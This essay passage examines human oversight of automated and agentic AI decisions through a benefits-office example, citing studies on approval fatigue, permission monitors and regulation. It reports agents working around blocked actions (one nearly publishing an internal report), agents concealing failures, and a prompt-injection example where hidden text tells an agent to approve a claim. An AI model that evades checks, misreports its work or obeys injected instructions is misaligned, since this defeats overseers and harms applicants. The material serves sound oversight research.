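Whether that is enough depends on the check. The radiologists in the breast screening study did their job properly in 21 seconds per examination without AI. The US Food and Nutrition Service estimates that a state reviewer needs about nine hours, 180 times as long as three minutes, to complete the worksheet for one food assistance case in a quality audit. That audit involves interviewing the household and confirming its income with outside sources, which is much more than a caseworker needs to do for every applicant. But nine hours is a realistic figure for establishing whether a benefit decision was right.

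Real reviewers can have much less than three minutes. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims whose tests did not match the diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to refuse more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to open a patient's file. Cigna replied that the tool speeds up payment of routine claims and is used only after patients have been treated.

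The benefits office's caseworker might need 12 minutes to add up a roofer's monthly incomes and compare the total with the limit. At that rate, she could properly check 40 of her 160 files, and the office would need four caseworkers to check them all. If only 16 files carry a recommendation to refuse, she could spend 12 minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of the other 144.

A daily target discourages overrides when they take longer than accepting the output. Suppose a caseworker must process 160 files in an eight-hour day. Accepting an output takes 2.5 minutes, but overriding it takes 15 because she has to write reasons and enter a new decision. Accepting all 160 takes 400 minutes, and each override adds 12.5, so she has time for six. If 5 per cent of the outputs are wrong, she needs to override eight and will finish 20 minutes late. A colleague who misses all eight errors will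 finish 80 minutes early and have better performance figures.

The office can correct this by counting an override as six files, since it takes six times as long. It would then have to watch for caseworkers who override correct outputs to improve their numbers. The EU AI Act's duty to give overseers "support" may require a correction like this.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over that system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest operator. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France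 flight 447.

The Tempe crash had a similar aftermath. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Another prosecutor's office charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She bore some blame because she had been watching a video, but the criminal case dealt only with her conduct, not Uber's design decisions.

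"Humanwashing" is a related charge that people sometimes confuse with this one. Wilson and colleagues use the word for flattering language about oversight, such as a vendor's claim that its system is safe because a human is in the loop. They think the phrase misleads because "in the loop" has two meanings. Someone a colleague keeps in the loop receives information and normally doesn't have to act, while a person in a control loop gives instructions that change what the machine does. A caseworker who gets a copy of every refusal is in the loop only in the first sense.

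Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to describe a person as part of the process without saying what that person did. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it.

An organisation can humanwash without blaming anyone, as long as nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, the caseworker whose presence reassured the public is an obvious person to blame. Green's warning that agencies can use oversight policies to avoid accountability applies to both the reassurance and the blame.

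There is still a good case for holding a named person accountable. Otherwise the provider can blame the office, the office can blame the software, and the manager can blame the caseworker, leaving the person affected by the decision with nobody to argue with. Accountability can also make people more careful. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have this benefit. Caseworkers should therefore answer for the accuracy of their decisions rather than the number of files they clear.

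The named person should be able to change the conditions. British banks have worked this way since 2016, when regulators began requiring them to give senior managers individual written responsibilities. Regulators can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be the director who sets caseloads and signed the contract with the provider. The caseworker would still answer for what she controls, such as whether she opened the file in the 12 minutes she had.

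### Loss of skill

Overseers need to maintain their skills, as well as having time and authority. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes those skills harder to maintain. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Operators then get little practice, but they need more skill than before because they mostly take over in unusual situations.

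Bainbridge also thought that the problem might appear late. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on their experience of running it manually, but their successors won't have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. A benefits office that replaces its experienced caseworkers with people who have only seen scored files could, without noticing, lose most of its ability to override the scores.

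The best-known recent measurement comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres, which introduced AI to help find polyps in late 2021. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

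The six-point fall has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be quite small. The study was also observational, so it doesn't prove that AI caused the whole decline. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have been busier. The result is still good reason for concern about doctors who use AI on some days and work without it on others, but the study didn't measure how well they reject wrong AI suggestions.

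Aviation research suggests that manual skills survive a lack of practice better than thinking skills do. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual control of the aircraft was mostly intact even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. A caseworker's job consists almost entirely of that kind of thinking.

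People may also lose skill because they talk to each other less. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professional expertise develops through relationships with colleagues, and that a confident score or a well-written answer can discourage people from asking for a second opinion. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than humans did. If the caseworker asks a chatbot about the roofer instead of asking a colleague, she is less likely to hear that she is wrong. The argument is plausible, but the study measured flattery, not the quality of oversight.

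### What organisations can change

**Protected authority to disagree** would address the fear of consequences. The office could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for an override made for honest reasons, even if it proves wrong, and could drop any requirement for a manager's consent. It should also audit refusals as often as grants. In the earlier example, if auditors caught one in five wrong refusals and one in five wrong grants, the caseworker would be safer overriding a refusal whenever she thought it more likely wrong than right.

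The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, also addresses incentives. Its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in June 2026, defines meaningful oversight as people having "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It proposes performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions, and monitoring after deployment by people who were not involved in building the system. It also proposes that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve what an AI agent recommends. Such an investigation should start with the reviewer's workload, because otherwise it will only give her something else to fear.

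**Second reviewers** help if they judge independently, but this is hard to arrange. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines to children in an Australian hospital. About 3,560 of the doses required a check by two nurses, but only 1 per cent of these got an independent one. In 92 per cent, the first nurse told the second what to expect or they checked together. The researchers found no significant reduction in errors from these checks compared with a single check. An office that wants an independent second opinion should therefore hide the first caseworker's decision from the second, and it has to pay for twice as much work on those files.

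**Rotation** can mean changing tasks frequently to prevent inattention, or limiting a reviewer's term to prevent habits and loyalties from forming. Laboratory evidence for the first dates from the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps and found that they missed more after the first half hour. EU aviation rules accordingly limit X-ray screeners to about 20 minutes of continuous image review. But a British trial with about 1.2 million women found no decline in cancer detection as readers worked through a batch of mammograms, and no benefit from having two readers go through the batch in different orders so that they would tire at different points. Inattention is therefore not inevitable in real work, and an office should check its own data for it before introducing task rotation.

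**Training** has to include practice without the system to prevent loss of skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. The benefits office could have caseworkers decide one day's files a month before seeing any scores. This would keep them in practice and give the office a record of their unaided accuracy. Banks would add regular contact with the system's developers, because neither group alone understands both the software and the work well enough.

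In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux proposes combining several of these remedies. He starts from evidence that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. Democracies have long faced the same problem with officials and respond with elections, courts and divided powers instead of hoping for better officials. He derives six principles from this tradition, applied here to the benefits office.

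| Principle | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Justification | The office gives public reasons for using human review here and for choosing these reviewers |
| Periodic mandates | A caseworker reviews scores for a fixed term, then someone else takes over |
| Collective decisions | More than one person decides difficult or serious cases |
| Limited competence | A reviewer can override a refusal but can't change the cut-off for everyone |
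| Justiciability and accountability | Applicants can challenge the review before an independent body |
| Transparency | The office publishes override rates and the results of tests with planted errors |

The proposal addresses a weakness in most rules on oversight, which assume that a suitable person exists and only needs to be appointed. It would also have exposed Poland's 0.58 per cent early, if anyone had published and questioned the figure each year. However, Laux derived the principles from democratic theory, and the evidence for individual parts is mixed, as the nurses' double checks illustrate. Fixed terms could do harm, because a caseworker who has just learned where the system fails would have to hand over to someone who hasn't.

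Small offices may be unable to do much of this. They can instead use the EDPS's rule that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. An office that can give its caseworker only three minutes per case would have to plan as though nobody were checking, for instance by letting the system approve applications but never refuse them.

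### Doubts among financial regulators

Banks have many more transactions than people to check them, which gave financial regulators particular reason to reconsider the human in the loop in 2026. At a February meeting of a consortium that advises on AI in British finance, members said that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt AI agents. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member expected errors to become so numerous and varied that people would struggle to detect them, and thought firms might have to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs. The minutes state that these opinions are the members' own and don't represent the views of the Bank or the Financial Conduct Authority.

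Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. At the end of June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a central banking conference that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent "is unlikely to be realistic". Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, says that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements may be needed.

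Their doubts are only about humans approving everything, which is one form of human oversight. The FSB's June draft still recommended human approval of each decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. For faster work, it described people stepping in when confidence is low or setting an AI system's limits in advance. The FSB's final guidance of 15 October called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like humans. The guidance is not binding.

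Making a senior manager accountable puts responsibility with someone who, unlike the caseworker, can hire more reviewers or withdraw the system. But that accountability works too slowly to help a bank customer whose account the system wrongly blocks. The customer needs someone to unblock it within hours, and the manager may not answer to the regulator until the next year. The FSB gives insurance claims as an example of where human approval fits, but Cigna's doctors were refusing such claims in 1.2 seconds each. Reserving approval for fewer, riskier decisions will improve on that only if firms use the time saved to review each remaining decision properly.

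## Oversight of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a database or an email account, with little human direction between steps. With an agent, the caseworker has to judge a chain of actions for each applicant rather than a single output. Many of these actions take effect before she hears about them, and she usually sees only a request for permission or a summary at the end.

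### Two hundred steps and forty requests

Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring system with an agent and uses it to process 20 applications. The agent takes ten steps for each one, including fetching the bank statements, working out the applicant's income, writing it into the record, and drafting and sending a letter. It must ask permission before it changes a record or sends a letter, so the caseworker gets 40 requests while the agent takes 200 steps.

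The agent estimates the yearly income of the roofer, applicant 14, from his last three bank statements, which cover his busiest months, and concludes that he earns too much. It doesn't need approval for this calculation. The caseworker sees "Update income for applicant 14?" and, a few steps later, "Send letter to applicant 14?" She could refuse either request, but she sees no reason to on her screen.

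If an agent asks its user about 40 of its 200 steps, and mistakes are equally likely at every step, on average four in five mistakes will occur in the 160 steps the user isn't asked about. Small error rates also add up over a long chain. If mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of getting all 200 right (0.995²⁰⁰).

The office could have the agent ask more often, but the caseworker wouldn't have any more time to handle the extra requests. Suppose she has 20 minutes for each 200-step job, and the agent attempts 100 harmful actions over 100 jobs. The catch rates here are invented for illustration.

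| Requests per job | Time for each | Harmful actions she is asked about | Share she catches | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, chosen for risk | 2 minutes | 70 | 60% | 42 |
| 40 | 30 seconds | 90 | 30% | 27 |
| 200 | 6 seconds | 100 | 6% | 6 |

More requests take more time to review, and a smaller share of them are harmful. With ten well-chosen requests per job, about one in 14 is harmful, compared with one in 200 when there are 200 requests. After a long run of harmless requests, approving becomes a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

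Asking a reviewer for approval less often helps only if someone chooses the right requests to show them. Ten requests picked at random would cover about five of the 100 harmful actions, and the reviewer would catch three of those.

### How often users approve, interrupt or look away

The most detailed figures published in 2026 cover Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Like the caseworker's 98 per cent, that figure can't show whether users read the requests. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They seem to engage more when they have something substantial to judge, although some will have rejected a plan because they wanted something else.

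Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

An automated classifier that checks each action blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 per cent. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so if they had reviewed everything it let through, detection would have risen to 89.6 per cent.

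Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a deleted database. The results also omit how often the check blocks safe commands, which an office would need to know to judge whether the check improves the work overall. Still, the gap between 14 and 89 per cent is so large that these objections probably don't reverse the result for obviously dangerous commands.

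Many users have stopped answering permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. An earlier analysis, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but users who approve every action have less need to interrupt, so experienced users may be making the same corrections at a different point. Not every interruption means the user caught a mistake. The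 most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent).

Agents are also harder to watch on some tasks than on others. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude estimated these percentages, and Anthropic found that it tended to overstate human involvement.

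Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This is a form of deferral, with the usual weakness that an agent won't ask about a mistake it hasn't detected, as when the benefits agent detected no problem with the roofer's three bank statements.

### The argument that oversight wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make people worse at overseeing them. They reason that nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to supervise an agent while it runs. That work usually falls to the user, who is also trying to get something else done. She has to judge each request as an expert would, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done, while new material appears faster than she can read it.

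People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that over time people also lose the vigilance and professional skill they would need to step in.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approvals. If a tired caseworker approves whatever reads smoothly, and the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next caseworker will find it even harder to check them closely.

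The evidence for these steps varies in strength. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention declines within a session, since detection fell by more than two-thirds as requests accumulated. The claim about lasting damage relies more on evidence from older forms of automation, studies of chatbots and developers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that measured brain connectivity in people writing essays, a very different task from supervising an agent. They present the feedback loop as a potential problem and don't demonstrate it in a working product.

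They propose six groups of remedies, shown here as they might apply to the caseworker.

| Remedy | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | She records her own view before she sees the agent's, or answers a question such as which assumption her approval depends on |
| Decision design | She reviews related actions together, after software has checked the arithmetic |
| Behavioural monitoring | The office looks for review times that fall while approvals stay constant, and plants known errors |
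| Training | She regularly processes applications without the agent, and learns to notice when her attention is fading |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes enforced breaks and shares long tasks with colleagues |
| Role design | Nobody who benefits from an approval is responsible for giving it |

Reviewing actions together could have saved the roofer's application. If the caseworker had seen all 20 income calculations in one list, with the number of months each was based on, a 3 in a column of 12s would have stood out, whereas it is easy to miss in 20 separate requests.

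Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data in performance reviews. A caseworker who knows that the office times her may also learn to wait before clicking. Mitchell and colleagues think several remedies should operate together, particularly those, such as breaks and audits, that still work when a caseworker's judgement fails.

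One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper accepts that this is partly true, but argues that no screen design can fix the tiredness that comes from approving requests all day.

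They give less attention to the possibility that software should do most of the checking, and they list automated checks as a supplement to human review. Anthropic's figures suggest that, for dangerous commands, human review should instead supplement automated checks. People would then have more time for questions these checks aren't built to answer, such as whether three months are enough to judge a roofer's income.

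### Limits set before the task begins

If the caseworker can't usefully follow the agent while it works, she or her office can do more beforehand. Baum and Laux named this as one way of being on the loop, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues later developed the idea in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). They argue that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns catches some harms only after they have happened.

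Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of times an hour. Before it starts, she gives it a "normative agenda", a structured set of rules, constraints, values and conditions for referring a matter to her. The agent works within that agenda. Afterwards, or when one of the conditions for referral is met, she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the agenda for the next round.

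For the benefits office, the agenda might look like this:

- **Rule:** use twelve months of income for anyone who is self-employed.
- **Constraint:** never send a refusal without a caseworker's decision.
- **Value:** when the evidence is incomplete, ask the applicant for more before considering a refusal.
- **Condition for referral:** hand over any file in which monthly income varies by more than half.

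A good manager also sets goals in advance and checks results later, without supervising every step. But Baum and colleagues point out that an employee learns much of what the manager wants through training and conversation, and can be asked whether she understands why something matters. An agent has no reliable equivalent, so people have to write down the broader purposes as well as the instructions. Baum and colleagues borrow the example of a self-driving car that responds perfectly to every pedestrian and junction but doesn't account for the passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The benefits agent could likewise complete each of its ten steps competently without serving the purpose of the office's housing support.

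The approach can fail in four ways. The office may write the wrong rule, the agent may misinterpret a good rule or not follow one it has interpreted correctly, or nobody may notice the problem in the logs. Separating these failures helps identify who should fix each one.

Baum and colleagues also argue that the person who sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because that person could have taken precautions. This would be fair to a director who chose the agent and its limits, but much less fair to a caseworker who ticked boxes on a settings page that the provider designed. She could be blamed for choices that the provider had largely made.

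Baum and colleagues give a philosophical account and don't test whether people can write agendas that work. That seems to be the main uncertainty, because the office would have to foresee the roofer's problem, or at least problems like it. Baum and colleagues accept that setting limits can create an illusion of control, and they keep real-time intervention for the situations the agenda identifies.

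### How regulators and lawyers treat agents

The EU's AI Act doesn't define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) considers this deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their design and agents clearly meet its definition of one. The benefits agent would be high-risk, just as the scoring system was. An agent that answers customers' questions mostly has to meet transparency duties, unless its output is used in something like a credit decision.

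A general assistant that tidies the caseworker's inbox probably wouldn't be high-risk either, even if it deleted the roofer's email with his accounts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise finds that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk, so the oversight duties in Article 14 won't apply to many of them.

Gardhouse and colleagues go further and argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. They begin with an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and had lost money by the end of the month. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An overseer had no single bad output to override, and someone approving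 each sale might have thought most of the discounts reasonable and noticed the problem only in the accounts.

It is also unclear what counts as "the output" under Article 14 when an agent produces a chain of actions. If only the refusal letter counts, the caseworker can intervene only after the mistake about income. Counting each of the ten steps behind the letter would leave her with 200 requests again.

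The two analyses differ on how much has to change. Gardhouse and colleagues want policymakers to change their approach soon, because the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries and stable risks when it goes on the market. Nannini and colleagues think the existing framework addresses the risks in principle, and they tell providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. But they conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently comply with the Act. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so providers had to interpret the Act for themselves.

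Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, so organisations face no penalty for ignoring it. It asks them to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they use it, and to define the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. It also covers testing, technical controls, and the information and training that users need. The framework is close to what Baum and colleagues propose, but in a form that a manager could use.

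The UK's ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026 and accepted responses until 20 November. The 37-page document doesn't create binding rules, but the responses will inform the coming statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

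Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that the ICO has made 30 requests for evidence across six themes. The ICO asks how firms record an agent's identity alongside its actions in tamper-evident logs, how summaries and audit trails show what the agent did and with whose data, and how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages. It concedes that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges".

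The question about stages matters for the roofer because an office could follow Baum and colleagues' advice carefully and still make solely automated decisions under UK law. The caseworker approves "Send letter to applicant 14?" early enough to meet the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful involvement, but she never sees the income data that those criteria require her to consider. Limits that the office set months earlier wouldn't count as meaningful involvement either.

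Members of the public who use agents at home are in a weaker position than the caseworker. In *data protection and privacy risks*, part of its earlier work on agents, the ICO considers it unlikely that these users know enough to deal with problems themselves, especially when an agent works at speeds that are hard to follow. It therefore makes suppliers responsible for good governance before the sale and for making sure that an agent suits their customers.

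### Alternatives to approving every step

**Limits on permissions** prevent some actions. The office could let the agent read tax records but give it no access to the payment software, or run it in a sandbox, an environment where its actions can't affect anything outside. Limits work without anyone having to stay alert. But they don't reveal harm the agent causes while staying within them, and the agent misjudged the roofer's income using only records it was allowed to read. Limits also tend to loosen, because each new task needs new permissions. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking for approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

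**Requiring approval only for irreversible actions** sharply reduces the number of requests. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions its customers' agents took appeared irreversible, which would be one or two in a chain of 200. The share would be much higher in the benefits office, where the agent sends 20 letters. The office also has to decide what counts as irreversible. A wrong income figure in a database looks easy to correct, so the agent wouldn't ask about it, but the roofer may lose his tenancy because of the refusal that follows. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses a different dividing line. He runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams.

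**Automated monitors** check every action and can alert a person when something looks wrong. Claude Code's monitor looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. At Anthropic, it stopped the agent from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

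The software developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant requests, but notes that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an agent in material it reads. For example, an applicant might put "approve this claim" in invisible text in a bank statement. In tests Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check switched on. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, and an attacker who practised against the current product might do better.

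A monitor also misses problems it wasn't designed to detect. The roofer's refusal involves no dangerous command, hidden instruction or leaked data, so a monitor that checks only for those would let it through. When the monitor blocks an action, Claude Code usually finds another way to proceed, and the user may never learn how close Claude Code came to causing harm.

**Later audit** gives someone time to read the whole chain. An auditor who sampled a month of refusals could discover that the agent used three bank statements for some self-employed applicants and twelve for everyone else. But the refusals would already have taken effect. She would also need the raw logs as well as the agent's summary, because researchers have found that AI agents sometimes conceal failures or give misleading accounts of what they did. Even a complete log is a poor record of omissions, because a bank statement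 the agent never opened leaves no entry.

The office can combine these measures, and probably should for refusals. The agent could prepare all 20 files without interruption but have no permission to send refusals. The caseworker would then get perhaps six proposed refusals, each with the income figures beside it, and spend her 20 minutes on those. Nobody would read the approvals until an audit, so wrong ones would cost public money, but they would not leave anyone without a home.

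### Stopping an agent mid-task

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web.

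Anthropic told Axios in November that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. It thinks the important thing is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. It doesn't think regulators should require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on.

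The two companies differ over what an agent should do when it meets an obstacle. Under Microsoft's draft, an agent should give up if it can't finish within the rules. Claude Code looks for a safer route after a block, which saves the user an interruption but relies on the check to recognise an unsafe route. The report nearly went onto a public site because the agent was trying to get round a failed upload. Giving up is safer in a case like that, but an agent that stops at every obstacle will send the caseworker more requests, and she will pay less attention to each.

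A promise that people can stop an agent also leaves open what state its work will be in when they do. Suppose the caseworker notices the roofer's three bank statements and stops the agent at step 137. Thirteen applicants have their letters, six are still waiting, and the roofer has the wrong income in his record but no decision. As with any system that halts partway, someone has to know which actions are complete and which to undo. If the office restarts the agent without correcting his record, the agent may use the wrong income and refuse him anyway.
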